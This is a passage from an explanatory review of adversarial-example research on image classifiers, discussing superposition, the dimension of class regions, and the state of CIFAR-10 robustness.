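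Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a network small enough for them to measure superposition directly. The network is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. Making features rarer led the networks to store more of them per hidden dimension. They let the attacker change each input by up to 10% of the average input length and measured the damage as the increase in reconstruction error.

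Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when pairs of features shared one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis also varied robustness directly, through adversarial training. Afterward, networks stored fewer features per dimension for the same kind of data, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large.

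Superposition makes a single layer only modestly more vulnerable. If 100 features of equal strength are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and we ignore the output neurons' thresholds, an ℓ2 attacker can change a feature's reading by √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much as without interference. In general, the factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension. For superposition alone to explain the fragility of deep networks, it would have to be very dense, or its effects would have to build up over many layers.

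Because nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a large network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations. These autoencoders try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. For a given number of active features, they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active features per image in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

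Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint features, so reconstruction may have improved because there were fewer features to reconstruct. Superposition would then have fallen because the network had become robust, rather than the other way round. The toy experiment is stronger evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, but changing how often features are present also changes the inputs on which Gorton and Lewis measured vulnerability. They think the change in inputs would hide the effect rather than create it.

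Superposition can be a mechanism within the statistical accounts. A layer with too few dimensions for its features gives a feature small weights on many unrelated inputs, and these weights add up under attack like the estimation errors in a linear rule learned from limited data. But superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples. The best rule in the shift model is still fragile, although it computes a single score and so has no features sharing dimensions. Richardson and Weiss also found that widening their network did not make it more robust. This counts against superposition as the main cause, unless the wider network used the extra dimensions to represent more features.

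### The dimension of a class region

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a class region as the set of all possible images that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%. Most of these images look nothing like a photograph. To sample the region, they start from random pixel noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

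They use two measures of how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio compares the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The first measure equals D if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one of them is above zero. The other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d), so the median ratio is 1.41 if d = 2 and 1.035 if d = 20. This method underestimates high dimensions when there are too few samples, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

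| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Class regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | About 250 | About 150 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio of a class region was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs of a class. CLIP's class regions were similarly large, even when the "class" was a string of random letters.

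Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. Their model replaces the region with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The point and the ellipsoid's centre are both uniformly random in the cube of possible images, so they differ by 1/6 in mean square along each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, this difference remains in full. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid reaches part or all of the way to the point. With D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d = D.

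That is still a distance of about 7, roughly 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The model therefore shows why large regions are closer than thin ones, but it does not predict how small real attacks are. The result also depends on the ellipsoid's size, since a tiny ball has full dimension but is still far from most points.

### What the 18 networks show

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions that were further from both random noise and real photographs. For the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional regions looked like horses, dogs or deer, while samples from most other regions looked like noise. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

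The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. None of these networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its class regions, and the training methods that make a network robust also change many of its other properties. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation by making the measured dimension depend on robustness. The samples start as random noise, which has a participation ratio close to the maximum. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change to the noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio stays high. With a robust network, the samples have to change much more and can end up more alike, which would lower the ratio.

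The 90% threshold also excludes many ordinary photographs of the class from the region sampled for robust networks, which give correctly classified photographs only 60% to 70% confidence. Ordinary networks often give them at least 95%. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because it sets photographs people have taken against every input a network would accept. The corresponding set for people would include noisy and distorted pictures, and nobody has measured it.

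Tanay and Griffin's example of half-black and half-white images shows that a classifier can be robust on the images it is meant to classify even when a class region has almost full dimension. Their linear rule labels an image "white" whenever the right half is bright enough on average, and nearly all the pixels can vary freely within that region. Random noise lies close to the boundary, but the images of both classes are at a distance of 35 from it. Training networks to have lower-dimensional class regions, without adversarial training, would directly test whether lower dimension makes them more robust.

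### How robust the best networks are

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Among the networks that Salvatore and colleagues sampled, one from 2020 reached 60.04% and one from 2023 reached 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, which was still the best result on the leaderboard in June 2026. Attacks within this budget cause that network to misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

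The computed limits leave room for more robust networks. The pairing bound on robust error is zero at this budget, and even Zhang and Evans's estimated limit of about 91% robust accuracy is roughly 17 percentage points above the best network's accuracy.
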